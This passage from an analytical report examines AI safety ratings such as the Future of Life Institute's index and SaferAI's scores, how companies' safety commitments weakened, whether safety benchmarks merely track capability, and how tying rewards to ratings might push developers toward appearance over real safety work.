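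### Sorting the 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute groups its indicators by subject, but the table sorts them by what earns a company credit. It splits what we have so far called disclosure indicators into publishing information and making promises. It also splits performance indicators into the safety work a company does (process) and the results of that work (outcome). We classified each indicator by the main emphasis of the Institute's one-line summary.

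| Kind | What earns credit | Indicators | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Revealing information | Elicitation methods, whistleblowing policy transparency, system prompts, behaviour specifications, G7 reporting, answering the Institute's survey, incident reporting, openness about extreme risks | 8 |
| Commitment | Promising, planning, signing or endorsing something | The four safety framework indicators, existential safety strategy, company structure and mandate, whistleblowing policy quality, EU code of practice, Seoul commitments, Superintelligence Statement | 10 |
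| Process | Doing safety work or putting safeguards in place | Dangerous capability tests, human uplift trials, independent review of tests, external testing, bug bounties, protection against fine-tuning, watermarking, user privacy, military use, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside research, policy engagement | 13 |
| Outcome | Good results | Four sets of safety benchmarks, safety incidents, whistleblowing track record | 6 |

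Elicitation means getting a model to show its full abilities. A human uplift trial tests whether people do a dangerous task better with a model's help than without it.

Some indicators could go in another row. A company's structure is a legal fact as well as a promise, and the indicator on military use covers both policy and conduct. But even if military use and user privacy counted as outcomes, there would be only eight outcome indicators.

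Disclosure and commitment together account for 18 of the 37 indicators, or 49%. If the Institute's reviewers weighted the indicators in each area equally, disclosure would make up about 17% of the overall grade, commitment 34%, process 35% and outcomes 13%. Commitments would make up a larger share of the grade than of the indicators because the safety frameworks area, which is a sixth of the grade, consists entirely of them.

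ESG ratings seem to do slightly better than AI safety ratings at measuring what companies do, since the OECD found that 30% of ESG metrics covered outputs such as emissions and accidents. But ESG raters have more outputs to count, because factories produce emissions every day.

### Who supplies the evidence

Process indicators cover what a company does, but reviewers usually learn about this from the company itself. To assess dangerous capability tests, the Future of Life Institute relies on model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. It found no such tests for the main models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and gave all three companies an F for risk assessment. A company that tested thoroughly but kept the results private could get the same grade.

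The Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". It leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely reveal them.

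Openness doesn't always help a company's grade. Z.ai told the Institute that it had not commissioned any external testing before release, and got the same F for risk assessment as the three companies that said nothing. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after it was using the model widely inside the company. The Institute criticised this and recommended earlier checks. Reviewers could not make the same criticism of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because neither said when its outside testers finished.

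One indicator gives credit for answering the Institute's own survey, which helps reviewers but doesn't make a model safer. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one would add 4/60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't answer it. Reviewers also use the answers as evidence for other indicators, so a company that ignores the survey may lose points on several of them, as can happen with ESG raters' questionnaires.

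Another indicator gives credit for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, the call for a ban described earlier. A company could endorse it without changing how it tests or protects its current models. A company can also earn credit for signing a commitment it hasn't kept. Among companies without a safety framework, reviewers gave slightly higher grades to those that had signed safety commitments. Mistral had signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework, but still had none in July 2026.

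The Index assesses companies' whistleblowing policies separately from their conduct. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The gap was widest at Meta. Its policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. This resembles the ESG finding that companies often did not keep their promises on labour practices.

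Mistral, which came last, objects that the Index penalises open models. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argues that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models. None of the 37 indicators gives credit for this openness. But Mistral also did badly on the safety benchmarks, which don't depend on how much a company publishes.

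### What SaferAI's scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI's 65 criteria assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once its model scores above 95% on a weapons test, although a model scoring 70% is already dangerous. The developer could get a good score for having a clear threshold. It could also get credit for promising an outside audit, even if it chose an auditor with little expertise or independence.

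Stelling and colleagues also take frameworks at face value. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI still scored 75% on the criterion for committing to publish risk assessments, tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for the highest score. (It did publish a model card for the later Grok 4.1.) Conversely, a company that works carefully but writes little will get a low score. Without an independent audit, outsiders can't tell which companies SaferAI has overrated or underrated.

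Good drafting can raise a company's score before anyone knows whether the company will do what its safety framework says. SaferAI advised G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and then ranked it third, with an overall score of 24%. G42's promise of yearly external audits scored 90%, the highest of any company. SaferAI disclosed its help, which is not evidence of bias.

Smaller developers may also find it easier to make promises. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company can easily promise to pause before building an extremely dangerous model if it is years away from being able to build one.

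### How commitments weakened

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Several commitments became weaker:

| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It "may" show outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | Law enforcement | It would notify them immediately | It "may notify" them |
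| Google DeepMind | AI that speeds up AI research | Gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace | Refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Internal oversight | Named three councils | Mentions an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Competitors | No provision | A small increase in risk compared with competitors can help justify a release |

xAI's draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version removed in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for hacking ability.

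Stelling and colleagues lowered the scores for the weaker commitments. They accept that the companies may have learned something or improved their internal practices while simplifying the public document. But neither company explained the changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were sensible revisions or a retreat from earlier commitments.

Anthropic did explain its revision. Its previous policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. It also committed Anthropic not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, drops that commitment to pause. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign government, but Anthropic no longer promises to do so itself. The company also promises a risk report every three to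 six months and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Governments had also acted slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

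A Future of Life Institute reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. It warns that if each company's promises depend on what its competitors do, they may all lower their standards together. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

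*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, is more favourable, though their first reaction was negative. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without similar protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it won't keep. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic will largely be grading itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, says many other close observers think Anthropic simply broke its commitments.

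Williams and Freund say that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the revision changed its promises more than its current conduct. A rater that scores commitments should therefore lower Anthropic's score, but one that scores conduct would have little reason to do so yet. The AI Safety Index covers both, and Anthropic's overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66. The company also kept the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−.

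The case also shows why a promise to pause is weak evidence of what a company will do. A company has to do almost nothing to keep the promise until a model approaches the threshold, so a rater can't tell a company that would pause from one that would rewrite its policy instead.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A rater could rely less on company documents by testing the models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with access to a model can run one. But a high score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model is generally capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often this happens.

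They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. If *z* is a model's scaled score on a test and *v* is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

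*C* = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*₁₂*z*₁₂

This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after adjusting the benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 0.68. The researchers treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

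| Benchmark | What a model does to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.33 |
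| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A developer can raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model, and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

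The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Suppose two models each know exactly how reliable they are. Model A is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while Model B is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

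Model A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Model B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Model A has a much better Brier score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Both models would get a perfect score on another measure, which compares only confidence with accuracy and had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

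A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable, since people benefit when models repeat fewer misconceptions. But a rater that wants to encourage extra safety work would be giving credit for something the developer was going to do anyway. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability.

The negative correlations are a reminder that more capable models can be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-5 can help people design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

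Later work suggests that the link with capability depends heavily on how researchers score a benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether an agent's actions were safe. Under a common scoring formula called F1, R-Judge results had a correlation of 0.76 with results on a test of general knowledge. When the researchers counted only how often a model recognised safe behaviour as safe, the correlation was 0.16. Another flaw of F1 is that it gives no credit for recognising safe behaviour, so a program that called everything unsafe would score 0.69, better than five of the models tested.

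The same study shows that correlations from small samples can mislead. The correlation between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. The comparisons between AI safety raters could mislead in the same way because they used no more than seven companies.

Safety benchmarks labelled as measuring the same thing also give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but for those labelled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near or below zero. Two raters who both claim to measure bias could therefore rank the same developers in nearly opposite orders. Differences of this kind, called measurement divergence, are the largest source of disagreement between ESG ratings.

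A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and benchmarks miss much of what happens after release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that companies with good benchmark scores faced lawsuits over users' suicides, and one reviewer described passing the benchmarks as clearing "basic functionality".

### Why published commitments still matter

Despite these problems, outsiders need published commitments to hold a company to anything. People could criticise xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card because xAI had promised to share its results. Stelling and colleagues could show that Google DeepMind had weakened its framework because the earlier version was public. Employees can also cite a written commitment, and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

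The commitment has to be specific to be useful in this way. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company work out its own approach and frameworks that let outsiders hold it to account, and they conclude that current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose. A company that is still learning may reasonably want flexible wording. But SaferAI gives more points for "we will" than for "we may", which at least encourages companies to write promises that others can check.

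Disclosure can also change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, they cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. But they had to report a measured result rather than publish a policy. The nearest equivalents for an AI developer would be its test results and the number of serious incidents involving its models.

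When companies choose what to disclose, they may leave out the most important risks. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies for mentions of AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample excludes developers that were still private, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which write more about misalignment. Saeri and colleagues recommend asking every company about a standard set of risks and what it is doing about each, so that outsiders can see what is missing.

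## What should we expect if rewards are tied to AI safety ratings?

Developers would probably spend more on whatever raises their grades, which today is mostly documents and promises. Whether they would also do more real safety work depends partly on whether the same people do that work and the work that raises grades. If they do, a small reward could increase safety work but a large one could end it, and grades would rise in either case. Evidence from ESG ratings supports some of these expectations, but others are based only on theory.

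### A job with two tasks

If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may teach the tested skills better but spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of jobs like this, in which a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others.

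One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder works. If a careless job is worthless and time spent on one aim leaves less for the other, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would lead the builder to rush. This result assumes that the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus.

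A simplified version of the model fits a developer whose reward depends on its safety rating:

score = *a* × *e* + *b* × *p* + noise

Here *e* is real safety effort, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and *p* is effort on appearance, such as polishing a policy. Each unit of safety effort adds *a* points to the score, and each unit of appearance effort adds *b*. The noise is luck, such as getting a strict reviewer. It averages out to zero, so a developer that cares only about its average reward can ignore it. The developer receives a reward of *r* for each point.

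Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so the numbers below are invented. Let *a* be 0.3 and *b* be 0.6, which means appearance raises the score twice as fast as safety does.

### When different people do the two jobs

Suppose researchers do the safety work and a communications team writes the documents, so neither slows the other down. The two kinds of effort then have separate costs, *e*²/2 and *p*²/2. The squares mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, as the company runs out of easy tasks and available people.

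A unit of safety effort earns *ra*, because it adds *a* points worth *r* each. When the developer is already putting in *e*, a little more costs *e* per unit. It therefore keeps adding safety effort until *e* equals *ra*. By the same reasoning, it adds appearance effort until *p* equals *rb*:

*e* = *ra* = 0.3*r*

*p* = *rb* = 0.6*r*

At a reward of 1 per point, the developer spends 0.3²/2 = 0.045 on safety and 0.6²/2 = 0.18 on appearance, so only a fifth of the added spending goes to real safety work. This share is the same at any reward *r*, because both amounts grow with the square of *r*.

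The score rises by 0.45, so the payer spends 0.45 on 0.3 units of safety work, or 1.5 per unit. Doubling the reward doubles the safety work to 0.6 units but quadruples the payment to 1.8, or 3 per unit. The scheme is wasteful, but a bigger reward always produces more safety.

### When the same people do both

Now suppose that the researchers who test a model also have to prepare the material for raters. Time spent on one job is then unavailable for the other, so the cost depends on total effort and equals (*e* + *p*)²/2. Suppose also that each unit of real safety work earns the developer *v* = 0.6 even without a rating, perhaps because safer products sell better.

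An hour costs the same whichever job it goes to, so the developer puts all its effort into the job that pays more. Safety pays 0.6 + 0.3*r* per unit and appearance pays 0.6*r*. At low rewards safety pays more, and the developer sets *e* at 0.6 + 0.3*r*. Appearance catches up when

*rb* = *v* + *ra*, or *r* = *v*/(*b* − *a*) = 0.6/0.3 = 2

| Reward per point | Safety effort | Appearance effort | Score |
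|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.9 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.08 |

Safety effort doubles as the reward rises from 0 towards 2, then falls to zero when the reward passes 2. The score doubles at that same point, and the payer sees only the score, so the scheme would look most successful just after safety work had stopped.

No real company would switch this abruptly, because its staff overlap only partly. A cost of *e*²/2 + *p*²/2 + *kep* covers the cases in between. Setting *k* to 0 gives separate staff, and setting it to 1 gives fully shared staff. When the developer does some of both jobs, its safety effort is

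*e* = (*v* + *r*(*a* − *kb*)) / (1 − *k*²)

Each unit of reward raises the value of safety work by *a*, but it also draws people into paperwork, which offsets this by *kb*. Once people are doing paperwork, safety effort grows with the reward only if *k* is less than *a*/*b*, which is 0.5 here. At a *k* of 0.8, for example, safety effort climbs from 0.6 to 1 as the reward rises to about 1.3, then declines gradually to zero at a reward of about 3.3. This is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result that the more a measurable task makes it harder to do one the employer can't measure, the less the employer should pay for the measurable task.

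### Which case fits AI developers?

To find out, someone would have to measure how many points each kind of work adds to a score, how much the two kinds compete for staff, and what developers gain from safety work even without the rewards.

Improving ratings probably takes more people away from safety work for some indicators than for others. A policy team can improve the wording of a safety framework with little help from researchers. But tuning a model to do well on a known benchmark takes engineers who could otherwise look for its real faults. Skilled people do seem to be scarce. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other projects. The move also shows that a developer can expand its safety teams with existing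 staff, which makes paperwork less likely to crowd out testing.

The best evidence of whether reporting competes with testing would be records of how safety researchers spend their time before and after a reward begins. The two compete if researchers spend more hours on reports and fewer on tests, but not if the company hires writers and the researchers carry on as before. Outsiders don't have these records, but they could compare a developer's grade with its results on tests that don't count towards the grade. If the grade rises and the other results fall, the reward is probably too high.

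*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three commercial reasons for developers to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 39% were about using human feedback better in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None were about risks from interactions between AI systems. The counts are old and leave out unpublished work, but they suggest that *v*, what developers gain anyway, is much lower for some kinds of safety work than for others.

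In the shared-staff case, if *v* is 0.1 instead of 0.6, the reward at which safety work collapses falls from 2 to 0.33. A reward of 1 would increase the safety work that also helps to sell products, but end the work that developers have little other reason to do. The public probably needs a reward most for the second kind.

Part of *v* may also be a reward for appearance. Customers and job applicants can't see hidden effort any better than a rater can, so a developer may improve its reputation by looking safe.

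### Predictions for investors and governments

The model includes little about who pays the reward, but the payer affects how large the reward is and who chooses the rater. The table grades four predictions for each kind of payer. "ESG evidence" includes the studies of government pollution ratings.

| Prediction | Investors pay | Governments pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers spend more on documents | ESG evidence | Theory only |
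| Developers choose the kindest rater | Neither | Theory only |
| Small score gaps decide rewards | ESG evidence | ESG evidence |
| Raters come under pressure | ESG evidence | Theory only |

#### Spending on documents

Some people already want investors to use AI scores. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) argues that markets need such scores just as they need credit and ESG ratings. Its author, William Cox, is a partner at All Scorings, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. The scores he proposes cover quality and economic impact as well as safety.

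An investor's rating would probably rely heavily on what companies tell their shareholders. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found that companies often list risks such as bias and privacy without saying how likely or severe they are. The content also varies widely between companies. A developer could cheaply improve on such disclosures by writing more. In ESG, both raters and investors rewarded disclosure and promises more than results. This evidence is indirect because no study measured what companies spent on documents.

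For governments, the prediction is only theoretical. In Indonesia and China, factories responded to official ratings by cutting pollution, but those ratings measured the pollution itself. A government that tied contracts to a grade based largely on safety frameworks should expect better frameworks. It would also offer a much larger reward than most investors do. If a developer borrowed $10 billion on terms like those of European sustainability-linked loans, a good rating might save it $10 million a year. A large government contract could be worth many times that.

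#### Choosing the kindest rater

Companies can't easily shop for a rating when investors pay for it, because the investors pick the rater. ESG funds in the United States mostly followed MSCI. Both theory and ESG evidence give little reason to expect shopping when investors pay, but it could begin if AI developers started paying for their own ratings.

Governments may create the problem by letting developers choose their auditors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license private auditors and large developers would hire them. Illinois already requires outside audits and sets rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access.

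Letting developers choose their rater can inflate grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose three equally good raters grade a developer on the 4.3-point scale that the AI Safety Index uses, and their errors are independent and typically about 0.3 points. A developer that can see all three grades and submit the highest gains about 0.25 points on average, which is most of the step from a C to a C+. Raters that want customers also have a reason to be lenient. ESG raters favoured their parent companies' clients, but this doesn't show that companies chose those raters for the favourable treatment, so the prediction that choice will inflate grades remains theoretical.

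#### Rewards decided by small score gaps

Under both Morningstar's globe ratings and China's factory ratings, the funds and factories just below a cut-off had the most to gain from crossing it.

AI safety grades can be very close too. In the latest AI Safety Index, Z.ai is 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. Suppose a government gives a contract to whichever of two developers has the higher grade, and their true scores are 2.1 and 2.0. If each grade has a typical error of 0.3 points, the worse developer wins about 41% of the time. A government that needs one supplier can't split the contract between them the way an investor can spread money across both companies.

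A government can avoid this by rewarding developers for being evaluated instead of for their grade. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would bar agencies from using advanced AI systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would remove the contest over small differences in grades, but as worded it would give developers no extra reward for doing well.

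#### Pressure on raters

Raters' bias towards their parent companies' clients is one sign of this pressure, and KLD's higher ratings for companies that shared an owner with it may be another. Similar ties could easily form around AI developers. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so one investment firm could now own large stakes in both Anthropic and a publicly traded rater.

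When a government relies on a rating, developers may put pressure on the standards instead of the rater. OpenAI's proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop its evaluation methods together with developers. Khan (2026), a critic at the Institute for Security and Technology, accepts that the government needs their expertise, but points out that a developer that helps shape a benchmark also influences what counts as dangerous. She also expects the government to hire many of its evaluators from the companies they will evaluate, which makes conflict-of-interest rules important. This worry is reasonable, but the ESG evidence doesn't test it.

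### Why a liability shield is riskier than cash

Fear of being sued is one of a developer's own reasons to do safety work, so it is part of *v*. Unlike a monetary reward, protection from lawsuits would therefore lower *v* as well as reward a high grade.

Suppose staff are shared and the reward is worth 1.5 per point. With *v* at 0.6, the developer does 1.05 units of safety work. If the shield cuts *v* to 0.3, working on appearance is worth more to the developer than safety work at any reward above 1, so safety work falls to zero. A cash payment of the same value would have increased safety work.

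Ball (2025) proposed a shield of this kind. Developers could choose to seek certification from government-authorised private bodies, and those certified would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Other liability would remain, so the scheme would remove only part of *v*. The certifiers' standards would have to make up for the part removed.

California considered a milder reward. An early version of SB 813 would have told courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The bill became law in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the final version as dealing with how to choose and regulate the organisations that assess AI systems, and does not mention the presumption.

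Two leading developers say they don't want general legal protection. In its proposal, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors". In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that following AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

### Is ESG a fair comparison?

ESG raters cover thousands of companies, while Khan counts about five frontier AI developers, so a rater can study each one in much more depth. Khan suggests that the government could assess them itself, since private assessors are mainly useful when there are too many companies for officials to handle. That would also avoid the conflict of interest of a developer paying its own assessor.

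But having so few developers also creates problems. If a private rater has five paying customers of equal size, offending one puts a fifth of its income at risk. Researchers also can't repeat the studies that exposed the weaknesses of ESG ratings, because those studies compared hundreds or thousands of companies. With only five developers, the safest would come first by chance one time in five, even in a rating that contained no information.

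AI systems are easier to test than most of what ESG raters cover. An outsider with access to a model can run the same test many times, whereas an ESG rater can't rerun a year of a factory's operations. For some risks, however, there is no accepted test. Khan's two examples, loss of control over an AI system and recursive self-improvement (in which AI builds better AI), are among the most important risks. Testing a model also doesn't show how well its developer guards it against theft.

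Methods for rating AI also go out of date much faster. A workplace injury rate means much the same now as it did twenty years ago, but a test that was hard for last year's models may be easy for this year's. An earlier version of SB 813 would have required a state commission to review its standards at least once a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Even yearly reviews could be too slow, and lawmaking is slower still. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but that four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies must report.

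Outcomes are also less useful as a check, because catastrophes are too rare to show which rater was right. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, provide some evidence, but nobody knows how well they predict larger ones. Khan makes the related point that lawsuits can make a developer pay after a catastrophe but can't undo it.

Finally, AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than a company that hides its injury rate, usually to protect its image. Publishing the details of safeguards may help people defeat them, and Delaney and colleagues accept this as a good reason not to publish some research. But Khan warns that if developers can redact information for security or trade secrets, they could redact almost anything. A rater will therefore penalize some careful developers if it marks down nondisclosure, and reward some careless ones if it excuses it. In the model, secrecy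 lowers *a*, because safety work that the rater doesn't know about adds nothing to the score.

AI raters have a better chance than ESG raters of examining companies closely, but less chance of learning whether their grades were right. The ESG evidence is therefore a better guide to how developers will respond to a reward than to how accurate a well-funded AI safety rating could be.

### A training delay that is hard to score

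On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

This seems like the kind of act that a safety rating should reward, because it was public, went beyond paperwork, and could reduce Anthropic's lead. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

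Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (about 5–7% of six weeks), because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

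Anthropic also announced a second step, which looks smaller but may matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

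A rater that scored companies on how much they gave up would probably give more credit for the six-week delay, while one that scored the effect on dangerous capabilities would give more for the 14-day wait. Neither would measure whether the delay achieved Anthropic's stated aim of better security and alignment. A rater could judge that only after seeing what the company did with the time, and some of the security work would have to stay secret.

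It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay might be safetywashing, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. There is no public evidence that the delay was fake, but a rater that gave points for delays would have to check. Otherwise developers could earn points for gaps already in their schedules, much as borrowers earn loan discounts for targets they would have met anyway.

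Well-informed observers also reached very different conclusions. Lifland called the announcement a step in the right direction that did not go far enough, while Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) called the 14-day wait inadequate. When Anthropic made earlier changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A rater could score a standing rule more easily than a one-off decision, because it could check each new model against the rule.

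### Why an imperfect reward might still beat none

Developers already have strong incentives, mostly to improve capability. Investors and customers can see when a model writes better code, and they pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that a well-paid, measurable task will draw effort away from one that is hard to measure, so developers will tend to neglect safety if nobody rewards it. Tying rewards to even a flawed safety rating might at least reduce this imbalance.

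Developers also seem to respond to weak signals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz worries that some applicants name a practice only because they want the job. But if the account is even partly right, a public grade tied to a modest financial reward could also spread good practices.

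The two-task model also supports a modest reward. Suppose each unit of real safety work is worth 1 to the public. With separate staff, a reward of *r* produces benefits of 0.3*r* and costs the developer 0.225*r*² in effort. The payment itself only moves money from the payer to the developer, so the net gain is

0.3*r* − 0.225*r*²

This gain is positive for any reward below about 1.33 and peaks at 0.1 when the reward is two-thirds. If appearance added nothing to the score, the best reward would be 3.33 and the gain would be 0.5. The flawed rating therefore still helps, but it yields at most a fifth of the gain possible with a rating immune to appearance. With shared staff, a reward of two-thirds raises safety effort from 0.6 to 0.8, so a cautious payer could offer this reward without knowing which case is true.

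The argument depends on developers having enough reasons of their own to do safety work. With shared staff and these numbers, a reward of two-thirds does harm if *v* is below 0.2. A reward can also be too small. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that incentives can have a fixed cost, so a very small one may not be worth setting up. A company might not change its plans for a loan discount of $40,000 a year. A useful reward must be large enough that managers don't ignore it, but not so large that companies gain more by investing in appearance than in safety. Nobody yet knows where either limit is for AI developers.

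## How could a rating be made fit to carry a reward?

The best-tested way to improve a rating is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. An experiment in India found that this made pollution audits much more truthful. Giving auditors private evidence, combining independent ratings and paying for individual results should also help, but there is less evidence for them. None of these measures helps much when nobody, including the auditor, knows whether a safety method works.

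### Who picks and pays the checker

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

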